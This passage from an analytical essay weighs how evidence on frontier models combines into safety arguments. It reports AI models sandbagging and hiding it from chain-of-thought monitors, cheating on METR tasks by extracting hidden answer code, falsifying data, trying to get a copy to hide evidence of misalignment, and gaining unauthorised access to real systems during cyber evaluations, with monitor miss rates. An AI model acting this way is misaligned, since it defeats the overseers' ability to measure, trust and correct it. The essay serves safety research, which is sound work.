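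They caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three benign models. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagger they had missed. But they classified only two of the five models correctly, so they must still have suspected at least two of the benign ones.

In the first phase, the only model not counted as flagged was a sandbagger. This does not establish that an audit with no alarm is evidence against a model, partly because the scoring rules were uneven. Auditors had to be at least 90% sure that a model was sandbagging to get credit for catching it, but a benign model counted as wrongly flagged if they were more than 50% sure. The missed sandbagger may therefore still have looked suspicious. The first team had also designed the benign models to cause false alarms, which ordinary developers do not do. Taylor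 and colleagues warn that ten models, including five from a trial game, and one group of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

The elicitation results may be more useful for an inability leg. Training each sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming. That ambiguity does not undermine an inability argument, which depends only on the model's score after testers have drawn out its abilities.

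Training on examples from other tasks did not work, so testers would need a correct demonstration of the dangerous task itself. Testers may also find it easier to bring out the full abilities of models that researchers built to underperform than those of a model that underperforms without having been built to.

OpenAI also tested concealment by telling Astra to underperform. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the instruction cut accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then added an instruction to avoid detection, and had a monitor check Astra's chain of thought for sandbagging. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

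OpenAI also tested the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which has access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. This layer caught 2.1% of the cases on the software tasks when Astra was trying to avoid detection, and almost none on the multiple-choice test for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

These are miss rates of 89% or more, but the inability leg succeeds wrongly only if the sandbagging also lowers the score far enough. A drop of 16 percentage points makes a capable model look incapable only if the pass mark lies between its true score and its reduced one. Astra was also following an instruction, so the experiment measured its ability to hide underperformance, not its inclination to do so.

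Anthropic has also tested its behavioural audit on flawed models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 study listed in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*, used models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. Success there is reassuring about the openly harmful models in the four-model example, but the main problem was the models that hide that they are harmful.

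### Scores and test conditions

Capability scores can also mislead when the model is not hiding anything. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, with an expert level of 80%. Astra scored 63%, which on its own would support a claim that it lacks expert knowledge. But it had declined to answer some questions fully for safety reasons. When OpenAI counted those answers as correct, the score rose to 90%, which implies there were 16.

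Here a single cause could have supported two legs. The training that makes Astra refuse dangerous requests supports a safeguard leg, and the refusals would also have made the model look less capable, which would have supported an inability leg. OpenAI's adjustment corrects for refusals, since anyone can see them, but not for wrong answers that a model gives on purpose.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had a different scoring problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted those attempts:

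| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a developer claims that Sol would fail most tasks that take a person 50 hours. The figure from the usual rule supports the claim, while the figures from the other two rules count against it. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

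Counting cheating as failure lowers a model's capability score, which supports the inability leg, but the same cheating counts against the propensity leg. This error is therefore unlikely to make both legs succeed. The refusals are a more serious error for a stacked argument, because they make a model look both less capable and better behaved.

The test environment can differ from what the testers believe. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed other transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

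A claim in July that the scan had found every incident would have been wrong, and the error began with the list of tests to search. The same misunderstanding could affect several legs at once, because a capability test, a containment test and a later search for misconduct all rely on someone knowing what the environment allowed the model to do.

### How one system card combines the evidence

The evidence on Astra includes all three kinds of leg. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI cannot make an inability argument there, though it does make one for some other dangers, such as the most serious level of biological risk. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, which is evidence for a propensity leg, and it monitors Astra's use of tools as a safeguard.

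OpenAI does check how likely its monitoring would be to give a good result if the conclusion drawn from it were false, by instructing Astra to misbehave and counting how often the monitors notice. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that could see the whole run caught every successful attack. In a test where Astra sabotaged OpenAI's own code, a similar monitor caught almost all of it. The sandbagging results above came from the same programme, so OpenAI published its monitors' failures as well as their successes.

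In one of the system card's alignment tests, Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Six days after publication, it revised the card to add that readers should weigh the absence of failures against evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The card's chapters on alignment and monitoring do not estimate how often a model with concealed harmful aims would also have left the targets alone, and they give no such figure for the other alignment tests.

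Apollo Research came closer to answering that question. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo still did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because rates of awareness were high and the testing period was short. This amounts to assigning a likelihood ratio close to 1.

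OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's, but cites the alignment results as a reason to release Astra anyway. This reasoning is sound only if the alignment results do not depend on monitoring the chain of thought, and some of them do. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the monitor were only 47% as likely to detect serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

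There is reason to think the true difference is not zero. Some serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, is visible in a model's actions, and the result with the planted targets is also about what the models did. These parts of the alignment evidence can offset a loss of visibility into Astra's reasoning, while the count of flags offsets much less of it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals more explicitly with the connection between legs. It separates the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities from claims about their dispositions and about whether safeguards would prevent harm. It lists limitations, including that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. Either could affect more than one of those claims.

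Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 separately claims that the model was unable to undermine the assessment of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This claim addresses whether a harmful model could have produced the good results, but it makes the propensity leg depend on a claim of inability. If the model were more capable than Anthropic thought, the inability leg would be wrong and the alignment assessment would also lose one of its supports.

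### The missing joint probability

If researchers found that a harmful model would pass an inability test half the time and a propensity test half the time, the chance that it would pass both could still be anything from zero to 50%. Among harmful models that passed the inability test, anywhere from none to all could pass the propensity test. That share determines whether the second leg helps, and separate pass rates like these don't constrain it.

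Researchers could measure the joint rate for models they have built themselves. The auditing game looked for hidden underperformance, and Anthropic's study looked for overt sabotage. If researchers gave the same flawed models both a capability test and a propensity test, and recorded how often each model passed both, they could at least see whether the passes tend to occur together. They would also need the joint rate for harmless models, for comparison.

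The result would still apply only to artificial cases. A model that learned to conceal harmful aims during ordinary training might behave differently from one that researchers trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think that a sandbagger that reasons about its strategy could be easier to detect, because its reasoning might reveal the sandbagging, or harder, because it could adapt to the auditors' methods. Researchers have no confirmed set of real harmful models on which to test this.

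### Assessors and unusually clean records

Better results on a propensity test could, in some circumstances, make METR more worried. In its June 2026 report on Sol, METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some reassurance from how easy these faults were to see. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report them, OpenAI would probably also detect something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer such faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

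These two reactions fit the averaging rule, under which, if a failure would reassure an assessor, a success must worry them. The match is inexact because METR was comparing one model with its successors, not two possible results for the same model. METR also had particular reasons for suspicion. OpenAI had told it about an incident in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, and METR had seen Sol reason at length about the tests.

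Astra, which came out about ten weeks later, partly matches METR's description. It had far fewer visible faults than Sol, expressed more awareness of tests in the simulated coding tasks, and was better at hiding underperformance when told to. OpenAI concluded that it was better aligned. An assessor who shared METR's concern could accept the same measurements and be less reassured by them.

METR's remark warned about future models and did not report an actual fall in confidence. Anthropic did publicly lower its confidence in August 2026, when its risk report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the incidents in cyber evaluations, so confidence fell for the ordinary reason that the new evidence was unfavorable.

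In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best scores of any model so far on the company's behavioural audit, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 left the overall risk at "low". A scale this coarse can't show whether the record scores made Anthropic slightly more confident, slightly less, or neither. If a developer published its confidence as a number before and after each major result, readers could see such a change.
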